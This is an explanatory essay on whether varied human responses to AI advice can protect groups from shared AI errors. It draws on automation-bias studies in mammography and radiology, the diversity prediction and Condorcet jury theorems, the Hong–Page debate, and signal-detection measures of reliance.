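# Collective intelligence and error diversity: can varied human responses to AI protect people from its failures?

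## The question and the terms it needs

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to reach answers that its members could not match alone. Writers often confuse it with "the wisdom of crowds". Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, separate the two by how much the members interact. In a wise crowd, people judge independently and someone then combines their answers, often by averaging. Collective intelligence, in their narrower sense, comes from people working together and reacting to one another. Both kinds of group tend to do better when their members make different mistakes. An AI system that every member consults threatens this advantage, since one wrong answer can reach all of them.

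Suppose ten doctors each read the same mammogram with help from the same AI system. The image contains a small tumour, but the AI marks it as clear. If all ten doctors accept that answer, they all send the patient home, and a vote among them is no better than one doctor's opinion. Now suppose that four doctors accept the AI's answer, three search the image themselves before checking the AI's answer, and three ignore the AI altogether. The first four still miss the tumour, but the other six might find it if it is one that a doctor can see.

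Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested something close to this with ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme. The readers judged 60 mammograms alone, then judged the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool had missed a cancer in 14 of them. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers alone and 39% with the tool. If those medians held for every reader on each of the 14 scans, about seven of the ten would call the woman back without AI and about four would with it, so the majority vote would change from right to wrong.

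The researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI mistakes, so the result does not represent routine screening. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes it as a signal from one small study and compares it with a much larger Swedish trial, in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. If every doctor were told to ignore the AI, they could therefore miss cancers it would have helped them find.

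### What "protection" could mean

The claim is that people who use AI advice in different ways can, as a group, avoid errors they would all make if they responded alike. This requires that some people depart from the AI's answer when it is wrong, that they be right when they do, and that the group have some way of acting on their answers. "Avoid errors" could mean that the average person makes fewer errors, that the group's combined answer is more accurate, or that it is less likely that everyone fails together. The mammogram case shows how much these can differ.

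Suppose a doctor who judges the image for herself has a 70% chance of finding a tumour that the AI has missed, which is close to the NHS readers' unaided figure. Suppose too that the six doctors who judge for themselves succeed or fail independently of one another. The average doctor in the mixed group then finds the tumour 42% of the time, which is the figure that matters to a patient who sees only one of the ten. Nobody in the accepting group ever finds it.

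A vote does much worse. A majority of ten is six, so the vote finds the tumour only when all six succeed, which happens about 12% of the time. The chance that at least one doctor raises the alarm is over 99.9%. If one alarm is enough to bring the patient back for a second look, the mixed group will almost never miss a tumour on this kind of scan. But the same rule would also bring back a healthy woman whenever any one of the ten raised a false alarm.

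The example also doesn't show that variety is the best policy. Ten doctors who all ignored the AI would be responding alike, and their majority would still be right on about 85% of these scans. But they would lose the benefit of the AI's answers on scans where it is right and they are wrong.

### AI advice, reliance and q

*AI advice* is an answer or estimate from an AI system that a person sees before deciding. *Unaided judgment* is the answer the person gives without seeing that advice. A *shared AI error* is a wrong AI answer that goes to everyone who consults the system on that case. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) treats such an error as a common-mode failure, a single fault that disables several safeguards at once. Its other examples include a workflow that drops independent checks after the AI has performed well for a while, so a good record can create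 the conditions for a shared error.

*Reliance* is how far a person's final answer follows the AI. For yes-or-no answers, *f* is the share of people who adopt the AI's answer. In the earlier example, *f* was 1 in the first group of doctors and 0.4 in the second, assuming the AI did not sway the three who checked. For numerical estimates, *w* is the weight each person gives the AI's estimate. Someone who first thinks 100, sees an AI estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has a *w* of 0.5.

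Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct AI advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured both in teams that answered questions with AI help. The teams passed up 3.9% of their chances to take correct advice, and they followed wrong advice in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. When several AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%.

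A person can eliminate one of these errors by always accepting or always refusing advice, but this increases the other. Reducing both requires telling good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly suggests that advised people may fall short because they take too little of the advice or because they can't tell correct advice from incorrect. This distinction matters for groups because people who differ only in how much they trust the AI will disagree with one another, but their disagreements won't necessarily correspond to the AI's mistakes.

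The value of an independent reader depends on *accuracy where the AI errs*, or *q*, which is how often unaided people are right on the cases the AI gets wrong. It can be very different from their overall accuracy, and it can differ between two kinds of mistake by the same system. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI results and three times with results the researchers had made up. They analysed five of the readers. In four cases, the made-up result was normal although there was a cancer. Unaided, the radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers, so *q* was about 97%. In another eight, the made-up result was abnormal although the chest was healthy. Unaided, the radiologists raised a false alarm on these 51.4% of the time, so *q* was about 49%.

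The wrong AI results made both kinds of error more common. Misses rose to between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the AI, and false alarms rose to between 80.5% and 86.0%. A colleague who had ignored the AI would very likely have caught the missed cancers, but would have had only about an even chance of correcting the false alarms. These estimates come from five readers and a dozen cases. Because the researchers chose which images the AI would get wrong, the values of *q* reflect that choice and can't be used to determine where a real system fails.

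Taib and colleagues found the same split using a real tool's mistakes. For the cancers that the tool missed, *q* was 71%. For the healthy scans on which it raised a false alarm, *q* was 21%, meaning that the typical reader, working alone, was also wrong on about four in five of them. Oddly, the median reader's score on those scans rose to 39% with the tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report of the full study, includes one healthy mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false finding when unaided and two did with AI, although the tool displayed three prompts.

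The scores on those prompts were 35%, 35% and 10%. Readers who would have worried on their own may have taken a low score as reassurance. If so, what counts as "wrong AI advice" depends partly on where the maker sets the threshold for showing a prompt.

An experiment can give a value for *q* only if it includes readings without AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Inexperienced readers were correct on 79.7% of the images when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong; for very experienced readers the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because every reading came with a suggestion, the figures don't show how much of each drop was due to bad advice and how much to the difficulty of the images.

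The last basic term is the *aggregation rule*, the procedure that turns many answers into one. A majority vote and "any one alarm is enough" are both aggregation rules, and they produced opposite results for the same ten doctors. Averaging is the usual rule for numbers. *Beyond AI advice* studies a tiebreaker, in which a person and an AI system answer separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides.

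### Different responses, same errors

*Response diversity* means differences between people in when and how far they follow AI advice. The phrase comes from research on resilience. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) explains that in that field it describes how parts that do the same job react to a disturbance. Parts that react identically under the conditions that cause failure cannot back each other up. *Error diversity* is the degree to which group members make errors on different cases or in different directions. A group can have a lot of response diversity but little error diversity.

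Suppose the ten doctors are divided as before, with four accepting the AI's answer, three checking it and three ignoring it, but the six who judge for themselves all learned from the same teachers and overlook the same faint kind of tumour. Each of the six still finds 70% of the tumours that the AI misses, but they all find the same 70%. The average doctor's accuracy on these tumours stays at 42%, while the chance that at least one of the ten raises the alarm drops from over 99.9% to 70%. The majority vote's accuracy improves from 12% to 70%, because it needs six alarms and the six doctors now always agree. All ten doctors send the patient home in the remaining 30% of cases, four because they trusted the AI and six because they looked and saw nothing.

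Real readers show part of this pattern. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, gave nine radiologists twenty brain scans, ten of which carried a false AI finding of an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Without AI, the three least experienced readers rated the aneurysm "certainly absent" in 63.3% of their readings of those ten scans. When they saw the false findings, the share fell to 23.3%. The three most experienced readers saw the same false findings and stayed at 63.3%.

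The experienced readers were the better check on the AI, but still not a reliable one. They recommended further imaging in nine of their 30 readings of these findings with the AI, and in eleven without it. The AI had mostly marked loops and small widenings of normal vessels, which people can also mistake for aneurysms. So some readers were wrong even though the AI had not swayed them.

How often people change their minds after seeing AI output doesn't show whether they make different errors. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared two reader positions on the same 758 mammograms, first without AI and later with it. In one position, which two radiologists shared, 21% of positive readings changed to negative, and in the other 41% did. Most of the changes were correct, but 25 in one position and 32 in the other dismissed a real cancer. The gap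 between 21% and 41% is response diversity. Error diversity depends on how many women were in both the group of 25 and the group of 32, which the totals don't show.

A hospital also cannot assume that mixing junior and senior staff will produce the variety it wants. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists and found that AI help improved some and harmed others, and that years of experience did not reliably predict who benefited. In the two smaller experiments, experience did seem to help. These results may not conflict, because Yu and colleagues measured the effect of AI over all cases, while the other two looked at what happened when the AI was wrong. Training people to be individually better can also make their remaining errors more alike, a trade-off that *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports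 from a cancer-diagnosis experiment.

### The ox and the shared adviser

The hope that many imperfect judgments can add up to a good one is much older than AI. At a country fair in Plymouth in 1906, some 800 people competed to guess the weight of an ox after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton found that the median guess was 1,207 pounds, while the true weight was 1,198. Guesses that were too high had largely offset guesses that were too low. A crowd's accuracy depends on how far its members' errors differ in this way.

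James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) made the story famous and set out when to expect such a result. Each person should have some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of the known facts. People should form their opinions independently of those around them and be able to draw on local knowledge. There must also be a way to turn their private judgments into a collective decision. Surowiecki blamed the failures of crowds mostly on people watching and copying one another.

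A shared AI adviser undermines independence even when group members don't copy one another. Ten doctors who have never met can make the same mistake after consulting the same AI. Keeping people apart until they have answered can prevent imitation, but it doesn't stop the same advice from reaching each of them separately. The group also loses private information, because a doctor who accepts the AI's answer no longer contributes what she would have noticed herself.

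If the organisers in Plymouth had printed "expert estimate: 1,300 pounds" on every ticket, and each entrant had moved halfway from their own guess towards it (a *w* of 0.5), the median would have been 1,253.5 pounds. That is more than 55 pounds too heavy, compared with 9 for the actual median. Selling ten times as many tickets would not have helped. If the printed estimate had been 1,200 pounds, the same habit would have brought the crowd closer to the truth, and a good AI system more often has this effect.

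Entrants who ignored the ticket would have kept their own guesses in the pool, which is how varied responses could protect a group. The amount of protection depends on how many people ignore the ticket and what they would guess on their own. If they would also have guessed 1,300, ignoring the ticket would change nothing.

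## How differing errors make a group more accurate

The Plymouth crowd did well because its members' errors largely offset one another. When a group averages its guesses, a short formula gives the exact gain in accuracy. Different theorems apply to groups that vote or take turns at a problem, and these rely on other kinds of difference between people.

### Averages

Suppose four people guess a quantity whose true value is 100. They guess 80, 95, 110 and 135. The average guess is 105, which is off by 5, while the individual guesses are off by 20, 5, 10 and 35.

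Squaring the errors makes the comparison exact. The four squared errors are 400, 25, 100 and 1,225, and their mean is 437.5. The squared error of the average guess is 25. The difference, 412.5, is the variance of the guesses, which measures how widely they spread around their own average. The guesses lie 25, 10, 5 and 30 away from that average of 105, and the squares of those distances, 625, 100, 25 and 900, have a mean of 412.5.

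The same relation holds for any set of guesses, and its usual name is the *diversity prediction theorem*:

squared error of the average = mean individual squared error − variance of the guesses

To derive it, split each person's error into two parts. If x is a guess, c the group's average and T the truth, then x − T = (x − c) + (c − T). For the person who guessed 135, that is 35 = 30 + 5. Squaring both sides gives:

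(x − T)² = (x − c)² + 2(x − c)(c − T) + (c − T)²

Averaging each term over the whole group turns the left side into the mean individual squared error and (x − c)² into the variance. The product 2(x − c)(c − T) averages to zero, because c − T is the same for everyone and the differences x − c add up to zero. The remaining term, (c − T)², is the squared error of the average. Subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem.

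The social scientist Scott Page made the theorem well known. Machine-learning researchers use an equivalent equation when they combine several models, and *Balancing Humans and Machines*, by Zou, Liu and colleagues, credits it to a 1995 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. Since a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the group's average guess can't be larger than the average squared error of its members' guesses. The group doesn't always beat its best member, though; the person who guessed 95 did as well as the group.

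Making a group more diverse does not necessarily make it more accurate, even though the formula subtracts the variance. The formula is an identity that holds for any group, and both quantities on the right come from the same guesses, so a change that increases the variance can also increase the average squared error. The table shows the results if a fifth person joins the four.

| Fifth guess | New average | Mean individual squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
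|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 437.5 | 412.5 | 25 |
| 200 | 124 | 2,350 | 1,774 | 576 |
| 75 | 99 | 475 | 474 | 1 |
| 110 | 106 | 370 | 334 | 36 |

Adding a guess of 200 more than quadruples the variance, but it raises individual error by even more, so the average goes from 5 too high to 24 too high. A guess of 75 is less accurate than three of the original four, yet it improves the average because it is too low and the group's average is too high. A guess of 110 is much closer to the truth but makes the average slightly worse, because it pulls it further up. Whether a new guess helps therefore depends on the true value, which the group doesn't know.

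Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that the variance can never exceed the mean individual squared error, so raising diversity far enough must also raise individual error. He accuses Page of overlooking this in a lecture, where Page said that a crowd can only go badly wrong if its diversity is low. The guess of 200 is a counterexample, since it leaves the group with both a large variance and a large error. Romaniega acknowledges that Page gets the point right in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where Page says that picking the three most diverse forecasters makes even less sense than picking the three most accurate.

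The variance also doesn't measure error that everybody shares. If all four people had guessed 30 higher, the variance would still be 412.5, but the average would be 135 and its squared error 1,225. An organisation can compute the variance of its staff's estimates on the day they make them, but it can't compute the shared error until it learns the true value.

When people draw on a common source of information, their individual errors often shrink and their guesses move closer together. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (Atwell and Twyman, 2023) describes this as a race between individual accuracy and diversity. Their average guess improves only if the mean individual squared error falls by more than the variance does. The same condition determines whether showing an AI estimate to all four guessers would help them as a group.

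### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about majority votes in 1785. His *jury theorem* applies to questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right and that this chance is above one half. It also assumes independence: one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. (The group should have an odd number of voters, to avoid ties.)

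Three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 78.4% of the time. Adding two more such voters can change the result only if the first three split two to one. The new voters correct a wrong majority if only one of the first three was right and both new voters are right, which happens in 18.9% × 49%, or about 9.3%, of cases. They overturn a correct majority if two of the first three were right and both new voters are wrong, which happens in 44.1% × 9%, or about 4.0%, of cases. The net gain is 5.3 percentage points, so five voters reach a correct majority about 84% of the time, and eleven would do so 92% of the time.

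If independent voters are each right only 30% of the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter. Five such voters reach a correct majority only 16% of the time.

Independence matters just as much. If five voters always agree, their majority is still right only 70% of the time. Atwell and Twyman say the theorem's conditions "rarely, if ever, apply". Real voters have usually read some of the same things or learned from the same people.

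### Votes that go wrong together

Most groups fall somewhere between independence and perfect agreement. Suppose five voters always give the same answer as each other on half of the cases and judge the other half independently, and each is right 70% of the time on both halves. The correlation between any two voters' errors is then 0.5. Their majority is right on 70% of the first half and 84% of the second, or 77% overall. Adding voters improves accuracy only on the independent half, so even an enormous group would not exceed 85%.

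Zou and colleagues derive a similar ceiling for groups that add up their members' scores for each possible answer. Their model assumes that members are equally accurate and that their errors are bell-shaped. If the errors of every pair of members have correlation ρ, a group of n members is as accurate as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent members. With a correlation of 0.5, five members are as accurate as about 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are as accurate as 1.98. Adding more members brings this figure closer to two, but it never reaches two.

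Condorcet's conclusion can hold even when votes are somewhat correlated. Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that a majority can still outperform its average member if the average correlation between votes stays below a limit that depends on the group's size and accuracy. But the average correlation gives only limited information about how many people are wrong on the same case, which determines whether the majority is wrong.

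If three voters are each right on 14 of the same 20 cases and all fail on the same six, their majority is right 14 times. If no two of them fail on the same case, every case gets at least two correct votes and the majority is right all 20 times. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right only about 78% of the time.

Now suppose all three are right on 11 cases and only one is right on each of the other nine, with each voter right on three of those nine. Each still has 14 correct answers, but the majority is right only 11 times, or 55%. These voters disagree on nearly half of the cases and would do better if they always agreed. The correlation between their errors is about 0.29. Three equally accurate voters with the same correlation would reach 76% if, like the five above, they sometimes shared an answer and otherwise judged independently.

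A person's overall accuracy can also hide a class of cases that most people get wrong. Suppose each voter has an 80% chance of being right on five cases out of six, but only a 20% chance on the sixth, which is deceptive. Each voter is still right 70% of the time overall. On the deceptive cases, a majority vote among five people is right only 6% of the time, and one among 101 people is almost never right. Over all cases, a group of five is right 79% of the time, and a very large group is right about 83% of the time.

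Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a jury theorem that assumes voters are independent once the particular case is fixed, and that easy cases are at least as common as equally deceptive ones. Under these assumptions, larger groups are more accurate overall, but their accuracy need not approach 100%. The improvement comes entirely from the easy cases, and a patient with a deceptive scan would be better off with one reader than with a vote among five.

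A wrong leader can produce deceptive cases too. Boland, Proschan and Tong studied voters who each have some chance of adopting a leader's opinion instead of their own. When the leader is wrong, a voter gives the right answer only if she keeps her own opinion and that opinion is correct. If voters alone are right 70% of the time, a large group outvotes a wrong leader only if each voter follows the leader less than about 29% of the time, since 0.71 × 0.7 is roughly one half. This calculation assumes that people are as accurate on cases the leader gets wrong as on other cases. That assumption can be badly wrong, as the gap between the two values of *q* in the chest X-ray experiment shows.

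### Background, method, judgment and error

People can differ in their backgrounds, methods, judgments and errors. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, warn that AI research often treats such differences as one quality called diversity, although the reasons for valuing them and the ways to measure them differ. They focus mainly on sociocultural diversity, which people also value for the sake of justice and fair representation, whether or not it improves accuracy.

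People from different backgrounds may still judge in the same way. The members of an admissions panel, for example, may come from five countries and rank every applicant by the same test score. People who use different methods may also arrive at the same answer. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, distinguish "identity diversity", such as differences in ethnicity or training, from "functional diversity", meaning differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions. They note that two people can differ in both respects and still behave identically on a given problem.

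Differences in people's judgments are closely related to differences in their errors. If everyone is estimating the same number, the spread of their guesses equals the spread of their errors, because each error is the guess minus the true value, which is the same for everyone. Two people who disagree on a yes-or-no question can't both be wrong, but they can when there are more possible answers, and their disagreement may then only divide the wrong votes among several answers.

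The diversity prediction theorem uses the spread of judgments, and Condorcet's theorem uses the independence of errors. Hong and Page's theorem uses differences in method, but only so far as they make people get stuck at different places. None of the three theorems includes people's backgrounds. Different backgrounds may well lead to different methods or errors, but whether they do has to be tested. Hong and Page caution that groups with varied identities often have more conflict and more trouble communicating.

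### Can diverse problem solvers beat the best ones?

Hong and Page imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants for their ability to solve a hard problem. All of them score between 60% and 90%. The organisation could hire 20 of the top scorers or 20 people at random, and Hong and Page argue that under certain conditions the random 20 would do better.

One of their problem solvers improves a solution until she gets stuck, then passes it to the next, and the group stops only when nobody can improve it further. Someone with a mediocre record can be valuable in such a group if she can improve a solution when the others are stuck. The solvers don't average their answers or vote, so their errors don't cancel out. Page says in *Making the Difference* that the benefit comes from combining tools, which can achieve more together than separately.

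Hong and Page tested the idea in a simulation. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each "problem solver" was a search rule with three step lengths, for example 1, 4 and 11. It checked the points that many places ahead and moved whenever one had a higher value. With steps of up to 12 places, the ten rules that did best alone reached an average value of 92.6 when they worked together, while ten randomly chosen rules reached 94.5. With steps of up to 20 places, the averages were 93.5 and 96.1.

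The random groups got this result with members that were, on average, only slightly less able than the top performers. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best rule scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3. The random groups' advantage shrank when the groups grew from ten to twenty members, because the larger group of top performers was more varied.

The theorem that accompanies the simulation has four main assumptions:

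- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver can always reach the best solution alone.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver would move on from it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Hong and Page proved that, under their model's assumptions, there are group and pool sizes for which a random group outperforms an equally large group of the top performers from a larger random pool. A large enough random group always reaches the best solution, because whenever some members get stuck on a worse one, another can improve on it. But if the pool is large enough, the top performers are all copies of the best solver, so they all get stuck in the same places.

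Romaniega gives an example with four possible solutions, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points in round numbers. Solver A can only turn a 25 into a 50 or a 75 into a 100, solver B can only turn a 50 into a 75, and solver C can only turn a 25 into a 50. If they start equally often from each solution, A finishes with 75 points on average and the other two with 68.75. Two copies of A still average 75, while A and B together always reach 100. Romaniega wrongly claims that a group without A cannot outperform A in this example. With his numbers, B and C together average 81.25.

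### The dispute over the theorem

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. She first showed that the theorem was false as stated. If two solutions have equal value, one solver may move from the first to the second and another may move back, so the group never improves even though it never gets stuck in the sense used in the assumptions.

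Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replied that a simple tie-breaking rule would deal with this. Romaniega correctly objects that a tie-break can only choose between the two equal solutions, when the best solution is a third one that nobody in the group can reach from there. Assuming that no two solutions have the same value, as Thompson herself suggests, easily repairs the flaw.

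Her more damaging complaint is that the repaired theorem has almost no content. She illustrates this with six solvers, chosen by throwing a die. Fifty throws select a random group that very probably includes all six. Ten thousand throws create a pool in which the best solver appears far more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that solver. Six different solvers, including the best, unsurprisingly outperform the best one alone. An employer who picks the top 20 from 1,000 applicants gets 20 different people, so the theorem can't be used to predict how they would do.

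Thompson also found that the simulation breaks the theorem's assumptions. Any rule that reaches the second-highest point on the circle will stay there unless the highest lies within its range, so all the rules can get stuck at that point. The theorem therefore doesn't support the simulation's result. She reproduced that result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves search methods in computer science. Groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

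Kuehn called most of Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, and thought she misunderstood how social scientists use mathematics. But he saw considerable value in her point about randomness. Daniel Singer disputed that point in a 2019 paper, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*.

The groups that Thompson printed suggest a simpler explanation. A group gets stuck at a point only if none of its members' step lengths leads to a higher point. Her ten best rules contain ten different step lengths out of a possible 20, partly because three of the rules use the lengths 6, 10 and 17 in different orders. Her sample random group contains 19, so it can escape from many more points.

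Hong and Page's diversity measure doesn't capture well whether rules get stuck in different places. It compares two rules position by position, so 1-2-3 and 3-1-2 count as completely different even though they get stuck at the same points. Ten rules could have the maximum diversity score while using only ten step lengths between them. The poor results of Thompson's most "diverse" groups are therefore weak evidence against the value of having people who get stuck in different places.

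It is harder to say how much the simulation reveals about human experts. Holman, Berger and colleagues, in *Diversity and Democracy*, criticise using the result to argue for democracy over rule by experts, and single out the model's "best-performing agents". These agents are odd stand-ins for experts, because each point on the circle has a random value unrelated to its neighbours', so there is no pattern for a skilled searcher to learn. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication of the simulation and of a related model, and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't provide reliable evidence of when it does.

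Whether diversity matters more than ability seems to depend on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more when people estimated a quantity, while ability tended to matter more on difficult technical problems. The second finding is a difficulty for Hong and Page, whose own example of a problem is designing an efficient engine.

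Hong and Page's result is easier to defend on a more modest reading by the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson, who takes it to show that "choose the best individuals" is not true by definition for every kind of group task. He compares the choice to picking a relay team, where a coach should obviously take the fastest runners. Each runner's speed counts in full whoever else is on the team, whereas in a search, a second person with the same blind spots adds nothing.

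Even this reading depends on nobody making a solution worse. Romaniega wrote a rival theorem in which one member of the diverse group can make a solution worse at a single point, and the search ends when two members keep undoing each other's changes. The group chosen for ability then outperforms the diverse group. His theorem is as tailored as the original, because he assumes that somebody in the able group can always make progress. But it is realistic to let a member make a solution worse, and this matters for groups that have to judge whether an answer is right. Hong and Page's solvers immediately recognise an improvement, whereas ten doctors voting on a mammogram don't immediately know who is right, so the one who finds the tumour can be outvoted.

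## How people differ in their use of AI advice

In the mammogram example, four of the ten doctors accepted the AI's answer, three checked it and three ignored it. In reality, the same doctor may accept one answer, reject the next and partly follow a third. People also differ in how well they can tell when the AI is wrong, which affects their usefulness at least as much as their trust in it does.

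### Ways of responding

A person who always follows the AI is right as often as the AI is. If she always ignores it instead, she avoids its errors as often as her own judgment allows (*q*), but she gets no help with her own mistakes.

A third person follows the AI only when she is unsure. This works if she tends to be more confident when she is right. Suppose the AI contradicts her on a set of yes-or-no questions, so that either she or the AI is right on each one. If she felt sure on 70% of the questions she got right and 30% of those she got wrong, she will keep most of her right answers and drop most of her wrong ones. If she felt sure on half of each, she will do no better than if she tossed a coin to decide whom to trust. A doctor has no reason to feel unsure about a tumour that looks just like normal tissue, so she may confidently reject the AI's correct warning.

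Someone who averages their own estimate with the AI's takes on part of the AI's error every time, as the entrants in Plymouth would have done with the printed estimate. With probabilities, averaging can even lead to the same decision as accepting the AI's answer outright. If a doctor puts the chance of a tumour at 20% and the AI puts it at 90%, the average is 55%, so a doctor who calls back every patient above 50% would call this one back.

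Finally, a person can check selectively, doing extra work on some cases and deciding based on what she finds. A doctor might look at last year's scan, for example. Which errors she catches depends on how she chooses the cases. If she checks only when the AI contradicts her first impression, she will never catch an error that she and the AI both made.

Checking AI advice also takes time. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) count that time against the advice in *The Value of AI Advice*, and argue that an AI adviser should stay silent when its advice is unlikely to justify the time. They describe people's responses to contradictory advice as idiosyncratic, varying with people's confidence in their own answers and the confidence the AI reports. They tested their proposed adviser partly on simulated people, so their work is weaker evidence of how large such differences are than that they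 could matter.

### Measuring reliance

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again. For yes-or-no questions, researchers count how often she switches to the AI's answer when she and the AI disagree. They learn little from cases where her first answer matched the AI's, since her final answer would probably have been the same without the advice.

For numerical answers, they calculate *w*, often called the weight of advice:

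w = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

The formula is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. Someone who goes from 58 to 64 after seeing advice of 60 has a *w* of 3.

People with the same average *w* can also behave differently. With an average of 0.5, one person might move halfway towards the AI's number every time, while another adopts it half the time and otherwise ignores it. When the AI is badly wrong, the first person always takes on half of its error, while the second takes on all of it or none.

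Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found behaviour closer to the second kind. A DGP is a data-generating process, in this case the hidden way the AI produced its recommendations. The researchers showed 377 people photographs of 160 faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. The AI, which used an age-estimation model from 2018, was right on 76% of the faces. Participants' first estimates were on the right side of 50% for 62% of the faces, and their final estimates for 66%.

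On average, participants moved only seven percentage points towards the recommendation. But they left their estimate unchanged 78.6% of the time, so when they did change it, they moved about 33 points on average. Thirty-two people (8.5%) never changed an estimate, 302 changed some but fewer than half, and 43 changed at least half.

Participants who were nearly certain changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted them. Those who initially gave a chance of 10% or less that someone was over 21 raised it from 2.5% to 31.8% on average when the AI recommended "over". Those who started between 40% and 50% raised it by only eight points. Whether people follow AI more when they are unsure depends on whether following means changing an estimate or switching an answer. A rise from 45% to 53% switches the answer to "over", but the larger rise from 2.5% to 31.8% does not. The averages also combine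 people who didn't change their estimates with people who changed them a lot, so some of the nearly certain participants may have switched too.

Kovach and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the participants fit a simple rule better than a version of Bayes' rule that allows for common biases. Under the simple rule, people keep their estimate if it already fits the recommendation, and otherwise move part of the way towards an estimate that does.

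### Telling good advice from bad

Signal detection theory describes how an observer decides whether a faint signal is present. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger et al.) applies it to reliance on AI by treating correct advice as the signal. The *hit rate* is how often a person takes correct advice, and the *false alarm rate* is how often the person takes wrong advice. Both rates include only cases where the AI contradicts the person's first answer.

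The theory assumes that each piece of advice strikes her as more or less trustworthy, and that she takes any advice above some cutoff. Correct advice tends to seem more trustworthy than wrong advice, but the two overlap, so any cutoff will let through some wrong advice or shut out some that is correct. The distance between the average trustworthiness of correct and wrong advice, measured in standard deviations, is her *sensitivity*, d′. The position of her cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages is her *criterion*, c. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

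d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of zero means a person can't tell good advice from bad. A positive c means she leans towards rejecting advice, and a negative c towards accepting it. The person who felt sure on 70% of the questions she got right and 30% of those she got wrong would have a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 30%, which gives a d′ of about 1 and a c of zero.

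The table shows four people whom the AI contradicts on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 60 of the questions and wrong on 40.

| Person | Correct advice taken (of 60) | Wrong advice taken (of 40) | Final answers right (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 5 | 80 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 54 | 12 | 82 | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| Dev | 24 | 1 | 63 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

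Ana and Ben rely on the AI equally, since each switches to its answer 50 times. But Ana ends up with 80 right answers and Ben with 50, which is ten fewer than he would have got by always switching.

Carla and Dev can tell good advice from bad about as well as Ana, but Carla tends to accept advice and Dev tends to reject it. Carla's tendency suits an AI that is right in most disagreements. Dev takes only one piece of wrong advice, but he also turns down 36 pieces of correct advice and finishes only three answers ahead of someone who accepts everything. A test that measured only resistance to wrong advice would rank Dev first and Carla third, although Carla has the most right answers.

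Like Dev, people in real experiments lean towards keeping their own answers, but they are much worse than he is at telling good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* pools ten earlier experiments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI wrongly contradicted people, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. When it correctly contradicted them, they took its advice only 34% of the time. These two rates imply a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. Much of people's resistance to wrong advice was reluctance to change their minds, since they also rejected most of the correct advice.

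The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements, and the people were right in about 52% of them after seeing its advice. They would have done better by always switching to the AI's answer. The gap was especially wide in an experiment on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time and the program 87%. A person who is more accurate than the AI does better if she tends to reject its advice.

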